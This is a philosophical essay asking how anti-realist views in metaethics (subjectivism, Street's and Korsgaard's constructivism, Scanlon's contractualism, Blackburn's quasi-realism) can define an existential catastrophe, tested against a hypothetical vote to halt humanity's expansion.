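Many subjectivists don't base value on what people actually want, because people want things out of ignorance, habit or addiction. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes doesn't value smoking. He also holds that a thing is valuable if we would value it under ideal conditions, which, as Nolan explains, means being fully acquainted with it in imagination. To find out whether the settlement is valuable, we would have to imagine vividly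 what it would be like to live there, and then see whether we wanted to want it.

It is unclear whether anyone could do the same for the alternative. Forethought thinks some of the best possible experiences may be so alien that no human being could have them and remain the same person, much as a bat could not learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. If the flourishing future consists largely of such experiences, the voters could not have imagined it properly, however long they debated. Their preference for the settlement would then be weak evidence of what they would value in Lewis's sense. But anyone who says that the voters chose wrongly would be equally unable to imagine that future.

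Idealised attitudes also underlie the most direct claim that writing about the value of the long-term future does not require moral realism. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), which opens Forethought's series on the subject, the philosopher William MacAskill says that the series often uses realist language because it is simpler and reflects how he tends to think. He adds that anti-realists can usually translate this language, reading the "correct" moral view as "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process".

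Under this translation, an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the future's expected value, as measured by the value function I would accept after ideal reflection. This definition gives anti-realists much of what they could ask for. Like a realist, I can worry that humanity is heading for an existential catastrophe, admit that I may be wrong about which events would be catastrophes, and try to find out. I can also call a future a catastrophe even if everyone living in it is happy with it.

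However, the translation introduces the word "I", which matters when two people disagree. Suppose one person says that the correct moral view condemns the settlement and another says that it doesn't. If realism is true, at least one of them is wrong. After translation, each is talking about the outcome of their own reflection, so both may be right. They would still contradict each other only if their reflections led to the same moral view. MacAskill says only that we can *usually* translate, and grants in a note that a person's sympathy for realism or anti-realism might affect whether they think people's moral views will converge.

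### Whether reflection leads everyone to the same place

MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that, if realism is false, reflection probably leads people to different moral views. They begin with two people who already accept classical utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. These two would still have to agree on what pleasure is, on which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and on which experiences are best, from a vast range that includes many nobody has ever had. If no objective fact marks out the best experiences, the two are very unlikely to choose the same ones.

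Moorhouse and MacAskill call these open questions free parameters. People who are not utilitarians have more of them, such as what matters besides welfare, how to trade one good off against another, and exactly how fast more of a good thing becomes less valuable. Reflection has free parameters too, because people have to decide how to resolve conflicts among their preferences, how much to trust an intuition over a simple theory, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. In the discussion under his post, Yudkowsky had already noticed another, which is that people might reach different views merely because they heard the same arguments in a different order.

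Today's broad agreement about values is weak evidence against this. Forethought points out that nearly everyone wants health, wealth and freedom because they are useful for nearly any purpose, and that this agreement may disappear once people have all the means they need. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

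How much this matters for existential catastrophe depends on the wording of the definition. Suppose two utilitarians, Ada and Ben, differ only about which experience is best. To Ben, a future full of his favourite is worth 1,000 and one full of Ada's is worth 50. At first, he sees a 1 per cent chance that humanity will adopt his favourite and otherwise expects a future worth 50, so the expected value is 59.5. If humanity then permanently commits itself to Ada's favourite, the expected value falls to 50. This 16 per cent loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe at any usual threshold. Under Bostrom's fourfold scheme, however, Ben can call Ada's future a flawed realization, because it achieves only a twentieth of the value humanity could have reached.

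A definition in terms of expected value works better when people disagree about what would be best, because those who never expected to get their ideal future lose little when it doesn't arrive. Both definitions work well in cases where people agree. Ada and Ben each lose everything if humanity dies out early, and a permanent tyranny that produced neither of their favourite experiences would be a disaster for both. Free parameters cause the most trouble in cases like the chosen settlement, where the verdict depends on exactly how much better the alternative would have been.

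Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against trying to remove the free parameters by finding the right way to reflect. If there is an objectively correct process of reflection, everyone who followed it might well converge. But people usually become subjectivists because they distrust the idea of objective correctness in ethics, and someone who does not endorse the supposedly correct process will ask why they should follow it instead of the one they prefer. If the right process for each person is instead the one that person would choose, nothing makes different people's processes lead to the same result. Forethought concludes that a subjectivist should not count on society converging on views that person would endorse.

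The dilemma is persuasive as an argument about what to expect from the future, but weaker as an objection to a subjectivist definition. Someone can accept that each person has their own process, that the results will differ, and that "existential catastrophe" therefore means something slightly different for each speaker. This position is awkward but coherent, and it does not require moral realism. The dilemma does rule out the assumption that idealising will turn everyone's wants into a single standard. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes non-convergence as a recurring difficulty for all theories like Lewis's.

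Some commenters on the argument expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want, particularly people who are similar to them now. Such wants would bring people's standards closer together and improve the settlement's score, since nearly all the voters wanted the settlement. The effect would be like moving from total welfare to the mixed standard, under which the vote destroys 60 per cent of the expected value instead of 98 per cent. Forethought is doubtful, because after enough reflection both you and the other person might be unrecognisable. Trusting that you would still care about each other's wishes is like a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

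Another hope is that humans would converge with one another even if aliens and machines would not. Such convergence would give subjectivists a standard for the whole species, and Yudkowsky's readers take him to believe something like this. Forethought acknowledges that the view is common but thinks it unlikely, because what humans share is not specific enough to guide them all to the same narrow target. If something about the world did guide them there, such as much stronger arguments for one moral view than for any other, it would probably guide other thinking beings there too. Forethought therefore thinks it more likely that either almost nobody converges or a wide variety of beings do.

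If reflection would lead everyone to the same attitudes, it hardly matters whose reflection we use as the standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future, because under the right conditions the dictator would work out what is valuable and want to bring it about. But if reflection would lead people to different attitudes, a dictator's idealised attitudes might be as remote from everyone else's as his actual ones.

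Smith gives a reason to think that we at least have convergence in mind when we make moral judgements. If one person prefers Turner's paintings and another prefers Pollock's, we put it down to taste, but if they disagree about whether an action is morally worthwhile, we assume that at least one of them is mistaken and ask for reasons. Smith infers that we take our moral beliefs to be supported by reasons that would convince any rational creature. He therefore proposes that an action is right if and only if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by certain principles of reason, and that all rational creatures would share this desire if they reasoned by the same principles. His example of such a principle is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable, other things being equal.

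Smith compares this to the principle that someone who wants an end should want the means to it. Almost everyone accepts that violating that principle is irrational, so the idea that reason might require a desire is not mysterious. But he does not claim to have shown that reason requires any concern for others. If it does not, he says, our judgements about what is right are all strictly false. We could then become error theorists, or we could settle for a revised idea of rightness that is relative to each person. Lewis, in the same symposium, thinks it would not help to call the disposition to value certain things a part of "rationality".

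Smith describes what people mean, while Moorhouse and MacAskill predict what reflection would do, so both could be right. In that case, people expect a kind of agreement that reflection would not produce. Even if Smith's principles were valid, they would not decide the cases that matter most here. Every rational creature might agree that pain is worth relieving and still disagree about the chosen settlement, where there is little pain to relieve. The question there is whether a comfortable world is a poor substitute for a vast one. To answer it, reason would have to fix the value of lives that nobody has yet lived, as well as the value of helping someone who is suffering.

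### Why reflection should count

A further question, raised by the philosopher David Enoch in his 2005 article "Why Idealize?", is why a subjectivist should care about idealised attitudes at all. We normally want good conditions for judging something because they help us detect what is there anyway, as when we take cloth to the window to see its colour. A realist can say that reflection matters for the same reason. A subjectivist cannot, because on that view attitudes make things valuable rather than detecting value that was already there. Enoch suspected that subjectivists idealise only to avoid embarrassing results, such as having to say that a poisoned drink is good for someone who wants it because they think it is water.

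David Sobel replied that subjectivists have their own reason to appeal to better-informed desires. We often want an option as we picture it, and if the picture is wrong, our desire is poor evidence of our attitude to the option itself. Better information lets us apply our own concerns to the option as it really is. Someone who reaches for a poisoned drink, thinking it is plain water, wants water, so correcting the mistake respects what they care about.

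The reply works well for false beliefs and for Lewis's imaginative acquaintance, but it supports only fairly modest idealising. The voters in the settlement already know the facts and have heard the arguments, so a more accurate picture might barely change their wishes. We would probably have to imagine them reflecting for thousands of years, or with much greater intelligence, to reach a different verdict, and it is doubtful whether the results would still express the voters' own concerns. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might strongly suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would spend the money on something else, because you would have found no rational justification for favouring your partner over anyone else. Few people would change their plans because of that suspicion. Forethought suspects that many would regard their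 fully reflective self as an alien creature whose advice they did not want.

A subjectivist therefore has to choose how much to idealise what people want, and subjectivism itself doesn't determine the right amount. A little idealisation keeps the standard recognisably ours but may leave our mistakes in place. Idealising much more removes more mistakes, but it makes the standard harder to know and gives people less reason to accept it.

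### Verdicts on the chosen settlement

The verdict on the vote varies widely with these choices. The table uses the same invented figures as before and assumes a speaker who cares only about total welfare.

| Whose wants, and when | As they are | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker's, fixed today | 98 per cent lost | still an existential catastrophe, unless the speaker would come to give the settlement far more credit |
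| A speaker's, whenever they speak | 98 per cent lost, until the speaker's wants change | as above, but starting from the speaker's latest wants |
| The voters', fixed before the debate | 92 per cent lost | a gain, if the debate was the kind of reflection that counts |
| The voters', on the day of the vote | 80 per cent gained | a gain, unless more reflection would change their minds |
| Those of everyone who might live in either future, fixed in advance | 94 per cent lost | still an existential catastrophe, unless the larger population would come to admire the settlement |
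| Those of whoever lives in each future, at the time | 100 per cent gained | a gain, unless the settlers would turn against their own world |

The third choice can reverse the verdict on the vote. Judged by what the voters wanted before the debate, the vote was an existential catastrophe. But if a long, honest debate is a fair example of ideal reflection, then what they wanted when they voted is what they would have wanted after reflection, and the vote was a gain. Anyone who still calls it a catastrophe by the voters' own standard has to say that the debate was not good enough, and what a better one would have changed.

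The voters value the settlement at 90 and flourishing at 100. Reflection would have to lower the 90 to below 25 for the vote to count as an existential catastrophe, even at the 50 per cent threshold. If reflection lowered it only to 40, the vote would be a mistake that lost them a fifth of the expected value, but not an existential catastrophe.

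## Taking the standard from rational agency or fair agreement

Constructivists look for a less arbitrary standard for how far reflection should correct people's wants. They hope to find it in the rules of valuing, the nature of agency or the terms of a fair agreement. All of these are procedures, and the political philosopher John Rawls distinguished different ways a procedure can relate to its result.

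If people make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of cash, whatever it is, is fair, or "at least not unfair", as Greif quotes Rawls. There is no separate standard of who ought to have won. A criminal trial does have a separate standard, since its purpose is to convict the guilty, and a jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. The vote for the chosen settlement was about as fair as a vote can be, so it matters whether a fair vote makes its result fair, as fair bets do, or only gives us evidence that the result meets a separate standard, as a fair trial does.

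### Street's standpoints

Street's constructivism is "Humean", meaning that people's values need not lead to the same conclusions. On her view, a fact is a reason for someone to act if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. She imagines two simple organisms, one of which values only survival and the other only its own death. If both come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it, even if neither knows about the poison. Either organism could be wrong about the plant, but Street says that neither is wrong about what it values, because neither has any other values that could count against the one it has.

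For Street, the rules of scrutiny come from what it is to value something. Suppose a man says he absolutely must get home tonight, knows that the last train is the only way, and sees no reason at all to catch it. Street thinks he is failing to make a judgement about his reasons, rather than making a bad one.

People have many values, which gives them more ways to be wrong. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, gives the example of Laura, who orders bluefin tuna although she thinks people should not eat endangered species. She may not know that the tuna is endangered, or she may know but fail to connect that fact with her order. Either way, she is mistaken by her own standards. She can also go wrong through lack of imagination, if she values looking for reasons she has not yet thought of.

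Street can therefore say that we should idealise people's attitudes as much as their own values require. A voter who backs the settlement without trying to imagine life among the stars has made a mistake if she cares about understanding unfamiliar ways of life, but not if she has never cared about such things.

Since this is a theory of reasons, it needs adapting before it can define existential catastrophe. One could say that an event is an existential catastrophe for a person if it destroys most of the future's expected value, as measured by the value function that withstands scrutiny from her standpoint. Other people may know better than she does whether an event meets this condition. According to Greif, Street ties the truth of a claim about someone's reasons to that person's standpoint, not the speaker's. So if two outsiders disagreed about whether the vote was a catastrophe for a certain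 voter, at least one of them would be wrong.

Even so, the same vote can be an existential catastrophe for one person and not for another, as under simpler kinds of subjectivism. If a voter's preference for a settled life holds up when judged by all her other values, Street would say she has made no mistake.

Critics of this view often describe ideally coherent eccentrics, people who know all the facts, reason perfectly and want something appalling. Allan Gibbard's example is a Caligula who wants to torture people for fun. Street's theory implies that this Caligula has a reason to torture. Hopster points out that everyone else may still have reason to stop him. He also cites experiments by Sarkissian and colleagues in which people were less inclined to treat moral judgements as absolute when the judgements concerned individuals from very different cultures, or aliens. The settlers' descendants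 might be that foreign to us after a hundred million years. The voters, however, are people like us, so the experiments give less support to what Street's theory implies about them.

Street herself has defended an even stranger character, invented by Parfit. This man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on a Tuesday over a milder pain on another day. Parfit thinks the man is plainly irrational.

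According to the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street asks us to imagine the man in detail. If his indifference ends at midnight, when Tuesday begins, his earlier self and his Tuesday self are like two people trying to thwart each other. If he stays indifferent all through Tuesday, he may feel the pain with detachment, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, and hardly suffer from it. Pictured this way, his preference no longer seems obviously irrational.

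The post objects that this changes the man's experiences as well as his preferences. To separate the two, it describes a case where he must choose whether a machine gives him intense suffering on Tuesday, while making him believe it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit thought.

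We can ask people who want the settlement a similar question. Suppose one voter gives no weight to anyone born after the year 3000. She would care about a group born in 2999 but not about an otherwise identical group born in 3001, so her reason can't be that the later people are too unlike her. Most of us would call this arbitrary, but if it fits everything else she values, Street has to say that she is not mistaken. The ordinary voters, who want safety and comfort for their descendants, are much less eccentric, so it is even harder to show that they are mistaken.

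Greif doubts that Street's procedure always gives an answer. Suppose a voter loves settled life and also longs for exploration. Whichever value she starts from, she concludes that she should give up the other. Street says she should start with the value she holds more strongly, because it is more truly hers. Greif replies that somebody who started with the weaker value might be reasoning badly but would still be valuing something. Street's rule would then be a norm brought in from outside, which her theory forbids. Without the rule, there may be no fact about whether the vote is a catastrophe for a voter torn in this way.

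Greif also argues that the theory prevents us from judging our distant past and future selves. He imagines a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets having joined. If the man knew the relevant facts when he joined, and none of his values at the time counted against his racism, Street's theory implies that he had no conclusive reason not to join. Greif concludes that, on this theory, the man's regret is mistaken, and we are equally unable to judge future selves whose values will differ greatly from ours.

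This would be a serious problem for a definition that has to cover the far future, but Greif's conclusion is too strong. Street may be unable to say that the contented subjects of a permanent tyranny have a reason to overthrow it, but people alive today can still have a reason to prevent it, just as they can under a fixed standard.

For Street, the procedure that matters takes place within one person's values, so a vote cannot replace it. The vote is usually only evidence that the settlement is good, much as a trial's verdict is evidence of guilt. Near-unanimity after years of debate is good evidence that the settlement suits most voters' standpoints, though they could all have overlooked something. But for a person who values living by collective decisions for its own sake, the fairness of the vote is part of what makes the settlement good.

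### Korsgaard on what every agent must value

Kantian constructivists hope to find something that every agent has to value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they think our reasons for being moral come from our nature as rational agents, and so apply to all rational beings whatever their interests or desires. Christine Korsgaard gives the best-known argument for this in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). In outline:

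1. Someone who can reflect on her impulses needs a reason to act on one of them.
2. She finds reasons in her conception of herself, for example as a parent, a citizen or a scientist.
3. She needs some such conception only because she is a reflective agent, who could not act without one.
4. So if she takes herself to have any reasons at all, she must value her own rational agency.
5. Reasons are essentially things that people can share, so she must value other people's agency too.

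Street thinks that nothing as substantial as a commitment to valuing agency follows merely from having values. She sees no mistake in a creature that could reflect and valued only its own death. Korsgaard would say that the creature's reason to die depends on its agency, so it is committed to valuing the agency it wants to destroy.

If Korsgaard is right, an anti-realist can condemn some futures by a standard that binds everyone. A world of people so drugged that they could no longer deliberate would be a catastrophe however happy they were, even by the standard of whoever chose to create it. A permanent tyranny that left its subjects no real choices would also be a catastrophe. It is less clear whether Bostrom's world of unfeeling machines would be one. If the machines could reflect and act for reasons, rational agency would have survived, and a Kantian who thought the world was worthless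 would need to explain what else was missing.

The chosen settlement is another hard case. Its people cannot change the basic conditions of their lives, but they still choose careers, friends, causes and beliefs. Whether the vote is a catastrophe depends on what exactly about agency we measure. These figures are invented, with the same odds as before and early extinction again worth 0:

| What the measure counts | Flourishing future | Settlement | Expected value without the settlement | Expected value with it | Change |
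|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether agency survives | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 per cent gained |
| How much people can decide for themselves | 100 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 20 per cent gained |
| How many agents ever live | 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 10 | 98 per cent lost |

Of these measures, only counting agents makes the vote an existential catastrophe, and it is the hardest to defend on Kantian grounds. Kantians tell us to respect rational beings, which is different from creating as many of them as possible. Parents who stop at two children do not disrespect agency. But this defence of the settlement also makes it harder to explain what is wrong with an extinction that everyone agrees to and that causes no suffering. Respect concerns how we treat existing agents, and it is unclear how respect could require that there always be some.

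### The shmagency objection

David Enoch, a realist, has attacked the whole strategy of deriving norms from agency. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) explains his objection by comparing agency to chess. The rules of chess specify how a knight moves, but they apply only to people who have a reason to play, and the rules cannot supply that reason. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the aims that agents necessarily have. The shmagent is told that it cannot count as an agent without valuing agency, and it asks why it should be an agent. If it needs a reason, that reason must come from outside the rules of agency, and Korsgaard has not found the source of all reasons.

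Ferrero replies that agency is unlike chess in two ways. We can refuse to play chess and do something else, but anything else we deliberately do is also an exercise of agency. We can also stop playing chess to consider whether it is worth playing, but only an agent can consider whether to be an agent. A shmagent who asks for a reason has therefore already joined in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, and one that only makes the sounds of the question without asking it poses no challenge.

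Enoch anticipated something like this and suggested that the shmagent might take part in agency half-heartedly, under protest. Ferrero grants that people can go through the motions of chess without trying to win. But someone who pretends to be an agent is pretending on purpose and is therefore already an agent.

Other philosophers reject the objection without relying on this reply. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from, and so overestimated the objection's force. According to *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no further reason to be agents.

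Ferrero's reply is convincing against someone who wants to argue from outside agency, but it offers much less help to a Kantian who wants to call the end of agency a catastrophe. Ferrero accepts that agents can decide to stop being agents. A person considering suicide follows the standards of agency both while weighing the reasons and while carrying out the decision. Ferrero also doesn't think agency necessarily justifies itself, since an agent who asks whether there is reason to remain one might find none.

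The same applies to a whole civilisation. Nothing in Ferrero's argument makes it incoherent for humanity to deliberate carefully and decide to have no more children, or to turn itself into contented creatures that cannot deliberate. Agency is inescapable for people while they are thinking about what to do, but it does not follow that a world with nobody left to think would be bad. To show that it would be, a Kantian needs Korsgaard's stronger claim that agents must value agency and not merely follow its rules. Ferrero does not try to show that substantive norms follow from the nature of agency, and he notes that critics think it is too thin a basis for them.

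If the stronger claim is true, a fair vote can make some results acceptable, but not all. Choosing how to live is an exercise of agency, so people can legitimately choose to live under restrictions that nobody would have been entitled to impose on them. But Kant thought that people could not validly sell themselves into slavery, because the contract would destroy the standing that allowed them to make it. A vote to abolish deliberation would have the same defect. The chosen settlement is far less extreme, but its voters bound a billion years of descendants who had no vote, and a Kantian should ask whether the voters could justify this to those descendants.

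### Scanlon on what people could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon bases his account of right and wrong on this kind of justification. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposes that an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The people judging the principles are looking for rules that everyone could live by. To test a principle, we compare the strongest objection any individual has to allowing the act with the strongest any individual has to forbidding it. People can object only on their own behalf, and we do not add up small complaints to outweigh a large one.

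A principle might allow humanity to halt its development permanently if nearly everyone votes for this after an open debate. The few who voted against the halt would have to live with it. But without it, everyone would face an even chance of early extinction, and early death seems a heavier burden than a comfortable life one did not choose. People born later could object that nobody asked them, but they would have good lives, and most of them would never have been born without the halt.

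The strongest objection might seem to come from people who will now never live among the stars. Whether they can object is the main question in the contractualist literature on extinction. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking that extinction would be wrong:

- it would prevent millions of people from being born;
- it would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation;
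- it would cause existing people to suffer pain or death;
- it would cause various psychological traumas.

She argues that contractualists can accept only the reasons about pain, death and trauma, because the others do not give any individual an objection. People who are never born have no interest in being brought into existence, and no one can complain on their own behalf about the loss of civilisation considered apart from its effects on anybody.

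How wrong an extinction is therefore depends on how it happens. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be terribly wrong because of what it did to its victims. If everybody freely decided not to have children and lived out their lives without pain or distress, none of the reasons Finneron-Burns accepts would apply, and the extinction would wrong nobody.

The condition about distress may be hard to meet. Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2012) that much of what we do matters to us partly because we expect humanity to outlast us. If he is right, even people who had chosen to be the last generation might find their work and traditions much less worthwhile. The settlement largely avoids this problem because its people can expect descendants for hundreds of millions of years.

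In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) challenge an assumption shared by Finneron-Burns, Scanlon and Johann Frick that people cannot have a claim to be brought into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek see nothing in these philosophers' moral theories that rules out such a claim. If possible people do have such claims, voluntary extinction might wrong an enormous number of them.

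However, this would not clearly condemn the settlement. The people who would live in it are also only possible people at the time of the vote, and most of them would never exist if the vote failed. They would lose comfortable lives, while the other group would lose a chance of magnificent ones. The other group is a hundred times larger, but Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, so its size does not settle the matter. Including possible people in the procedure therefore gives a very different result from adding up their welfare.

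Contractualists also have to distinguish the actual vote from the agreement their theory describes. Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle. A nearly unanimous vote is evidence that nobody could, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the people affected were not there. Someone who supported the halt after a fair debate has little ground for objecting to the result, much like someone who loses a fair bet, but the descendants had no part in the vote, so it does not weaken their objections.

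### What reasonable rejection presupposes

The word "reasonably" in Scanlon's test refers to reasons that must exist before the procedure starts. For example, we need to know that pain gives someone a reason to reject a principle and that mild envy gives a much weaker one. The agreement cannot determine this, because we have to know it to work out what people would agree to. Greif reports Street's complaint that theories like Scanlon's need another theory to explain where these reasons come from.

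Scanlon does have such a theory, and it is realist. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), he defends irreducibly normative truths about reasons, much as Parfit does. Although he is a constructivist about what people owe one another, a definition of existential catastrophe that adopted his whole view would assume realism about reasons.

An anti-realist could keep the test of reasonable rejection but adopt Street's account of reasons instead. The verdicts would then depend on what people value. Suppose one of the few dissenters is a coherent eccentric for whom exploration matters more than survival. On Street's account, she might have an overwhelming reason to reject any principle that allowed the halt, and her objection alone might block the halt. A contractualist could deny her a veto, but would need a standard for discounting her reasons that did not simply favour the majority's values.

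### From wrongness to catastrophe

Even if the test works, it identifies wrong acts, and an event can be a catastrophe without anyone having acted wrongly. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody could have stopped it. A contractualist might define an existential catastrophe as an event that people would be wrong to allow if they could easily prevent it. That definition covers the asteroid, but it also covers one person's drowning, so it needs some measure of how much an event destroys.

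One could try to build this measure from the objections that Finneron-Burns allows. Trauma aside, it would count the years of life that an event takes from people who already exist. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, immediate extinction destroys 320 billion years of life. A pandemic that killed 95 per cent of people at random would destroy about 304 billion, well above a loss threshold of 90 per cent. It would count as an existential catastrophe even if the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilisation within a few centuries and flourished. Voluntary childlessness that ended humanity would count as no loss. This is a reasonable measure of how much an event harms living people, but it picks out the wrong events for anyone interested in humanity's long-term potential.

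Contractualists can avoid this result by taking their measure of value from elsewhere. Scanlon intends his theory to cover what we owe to one another, not everything that matters. The loss of rational life and civilisation may be a reason to regret extinction even if it gives nobody a complaint. A contractualist who says this can hold that the voters' choice of the settlement wronged no one but was still an existential catastrophe. She needs a value function to decide whether it was, and the test of reasonable rejection does not supply one.

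Rawls's betting example has the same limit. The bets only move money between players, so their total stays the same. If the players had all agreed, after a fair discussion, to burn the money instead, none of them could complain of unfair treatment, but they would still have lost it.

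## Saying that everyone could be mistaken without moral realism

In Bostrom's story of the genie, everyone might agree on a wish and still choose a dismally flawed future. The wish cannot misfire and nobody is forced or outvoted, so the only remaining danger is that people misjudge what is good.

Suppose that humanity has reached technological maturity and everyone wants to create the contented world, where vast numbers of people will live in safety and constant pleasure but never learn, make or attempt anything. Everyone knows exactly what this world will be like.

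Whether an anti-realist can call this wish a mistake depends partly on what people would think of it later. If they would turn against it after reflecting, a subjectivist who appeals to idealised attitudes can say that they chose wrongly. If they would still approve of it after any amount of learning and reflection, a realist can still say that they are all wrong, but a subjectivist can say so only by appealing to attitudes from outside the group, such as those of people who lived before the wish. An error theorist cannot say that any future is better than another. Expressivists think they can sincerely say that the whole group is wrong without relying on independent moral facts.

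### Expressing a standard instead of reporting one

On the expressivist view, someone who says "the contented world would be a catastrophe even if we all wanted it" is voicing their opposition now to that world. They are taking into account everything the world contains, including how its people feel about it. A person can consistently oppose a future in which they would be pleased, as when someone dreads becoming an addict who is happy to be one.

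Simon Blackburn, who developed quasi-realism, starts from this kind of attitude and tries to justify the rest of our moral talk. In *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy* (2002), he describes moralising as a practical activity in which people express attitudes and put pressure on one another's plans and conduct. He calls the view "quasi" realism because people still talk as if they were describing a moral reality.

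Part of that talk is the claim that some things are bad whatever anyone thinks. Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, divides Blackburn's treatment of such claims into four steps. Applied to a permanent tyranny, they are roughly these:

1. "The tyranny is a catastrophe because we oppose it" means the same as "If we didn't oppose the tyranny, it wouldn't be a catastrophe".
2. Someone who asserts this expresses an attitude, such as a willingness to accept any tyranny that people have stopped opposing.
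3. Someone who denies it expresses a contrary attitude.
4. Both claims are therefore moral claims, and we should choose between them on moral grounds.

Blackburn finds the first attitude repugnant, so he denies that the badness of tyranny depends on what we think of it. He does not accept that a further, non-moral question about dependence remains, writing that "talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing". Most of his critics reply that this question does remain, and that an expressivist has to answer it by admitting that attitudes are the source of all value.

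Berker himself objects to step 1. Suppose that an act is morally required if and only if it maximises happiness. If a certain act didn't maximise happiness, it wouldn't be required, and if it weren't required, it wouldn't maximise happiness. But the act is required because it maximises happiness, not the other way round. Since the "if" claim holds in both directions and the "because" claim holds in only one, they cannot mean the same thing.

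Without an account of "because", quasi-realists cannot say how expressivism differs from subjectivism with a fixed standard. Both the expressivist and this kind of subjectivist say that the tyranny would still be a catastrophe even if everyone came to love it, and they agree about every other such conditional. They disagree because the subjectivist thinks today's attitudes make the tyranny a catastrophe and the expressivist does not.

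Berker suggests that expressivists could start from another use of "because", as in "She dislikes him because he's an inveterate liar", which gives the basis of her dislike. Similarly, someone who says that the tyranny is a catastrophe because it crushes people is expressing opposition based on the belief that it crushes people. Hardly anyone opposes tyranny on the basis that they oppose it, so an expressivist can sincerely deny that our opposition is what makes it bad. Berker finds a problem with this repair too, but it suggests what kind of answer might work.

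Another, simpler difference is that a subjectivist takes moral claims to report attitudes, and we can check such a report by studying the person who makes it. Beddor points out in *Fallibility for Expressivists* that a brain scan could show that you disapprove of stealing, but a reason to think stealing wrong has to be a reason to disapprove of it. Similarly, evidence that a voter dislikes the chosen settlement is not evidence against the settlement.

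Expressivists can also explain how two people disagree about the vote even when each is right about their own attitudes. Like a couple in a car who want to turn in different directions, the two can disagree without disagreeing about any fact. Expressivism itself does not settle which of them is right, so an expressivist answers that question by taking a side.

### Egan on fundamental error

The person who opposes the contented world disagrees with everyone who wished for it. Bostrom's warning requires something more difficult than disagreement, because it is addressed to the people making the wish, who have to be able to say "we all want this, and we might all be wrong".

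Blackburn explains doubts about our own moral beliefs by appealing to traits we admire, including being well informed, sensitive, mature, imaginative and coherent. We know that people who lack these traits form bad opinions, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that we never do. On this account, someone who worries that her moral belief is mistaken is worrying that she might give it up if she improved.

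In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan argued in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that this explanation covers many of our doubts but fails for the deepest ones. He calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would regard as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. His argument, as Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, reconstructs it, is roughly this:

1. To worry that my moral belief is mistaken is to worry that some improvement would lead me to abandon it.
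2. If my belief is stable, no improvement would.
3. So I cannot coherently think that my belief is stable and might still be mistaken.
4. But I can think this about other people, because their beliefs may be stable only because they started from a bad outlook.
5. So I am guaranteed against a kind of error that I think others can make.

The conclusion seems smug, and it gets worse if the theory becomes popular, because everyone who accepts the theory can claim the same guarantee. It also applies directly to the genie case, where I could say that a distant civilisation had wished for a dreadful world and would never realise it, but I could not say this about a group that included me.

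Ridge notes that we could judge whether a series of changes are improvements by the standards people hold now, by those they hold when each change occurs, or by those they end up with. He thinks Egan's argument works best with the standards held at the time of each change, since a believer has no rational way of abandoning a belief that survives all such changes. But each generation might also approve of the next step towards a contented tyranny by the standards it holds at the time, so it is not very reassuring that a belief would survive improvement in this sense.

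Blackburn replied that Egan conflates what a believer regards as an improvement with what really is one. A belief is stable if it would survive any change that the believer regards as an improvement, but it could still fail to survive a real improvement. I can therefore admit that my own belief could be stable and yet mistaken, because I might fail to recognize the improvement I need.

Ridge accepts this point but thinks Blackburn's account is incomplete. Quasi-realists promise to explain what state of mind each realist-sounding claim expresses, and Blackburn does not say clearly what state of mind someone is in when she worries about an improvement that she would never recognise. Beddor finds a further problem in Blackburn's remark that replacing a false belief with the truth is one possible improvement. The remark guarantees that no false belief could survive every improvement, but it makes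 the account circular, because Blackburn then explains moral error in terms of improvement and improvement partly in terms of the absence of moral error.

Beddor's own answer relies on a view of the word "might" that he calls credal expressivism. On this view, someone who says "It might be raining" is expressing some confidence that it is raining, not describing anyone's evidence. A dog, for example, can believe that its owner might give it a bone without having any beliefs about the state of its information. If that is right, "I believe eating meat is wrong, but I might be mistaken" reports a belief and then expresses less than complete certainty about it, without any reference to improvement.

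This theory explains how a person can sensibly make the claim that caused the problem, "Even if my belief would survive every improvement, it might be mistaken". She can suppose that her belief would survive and still not be certain of it. Beddor also correctly predicts that "I'm rationally certain that eating meat is wrong, but I might be mistaken" sounds odd.

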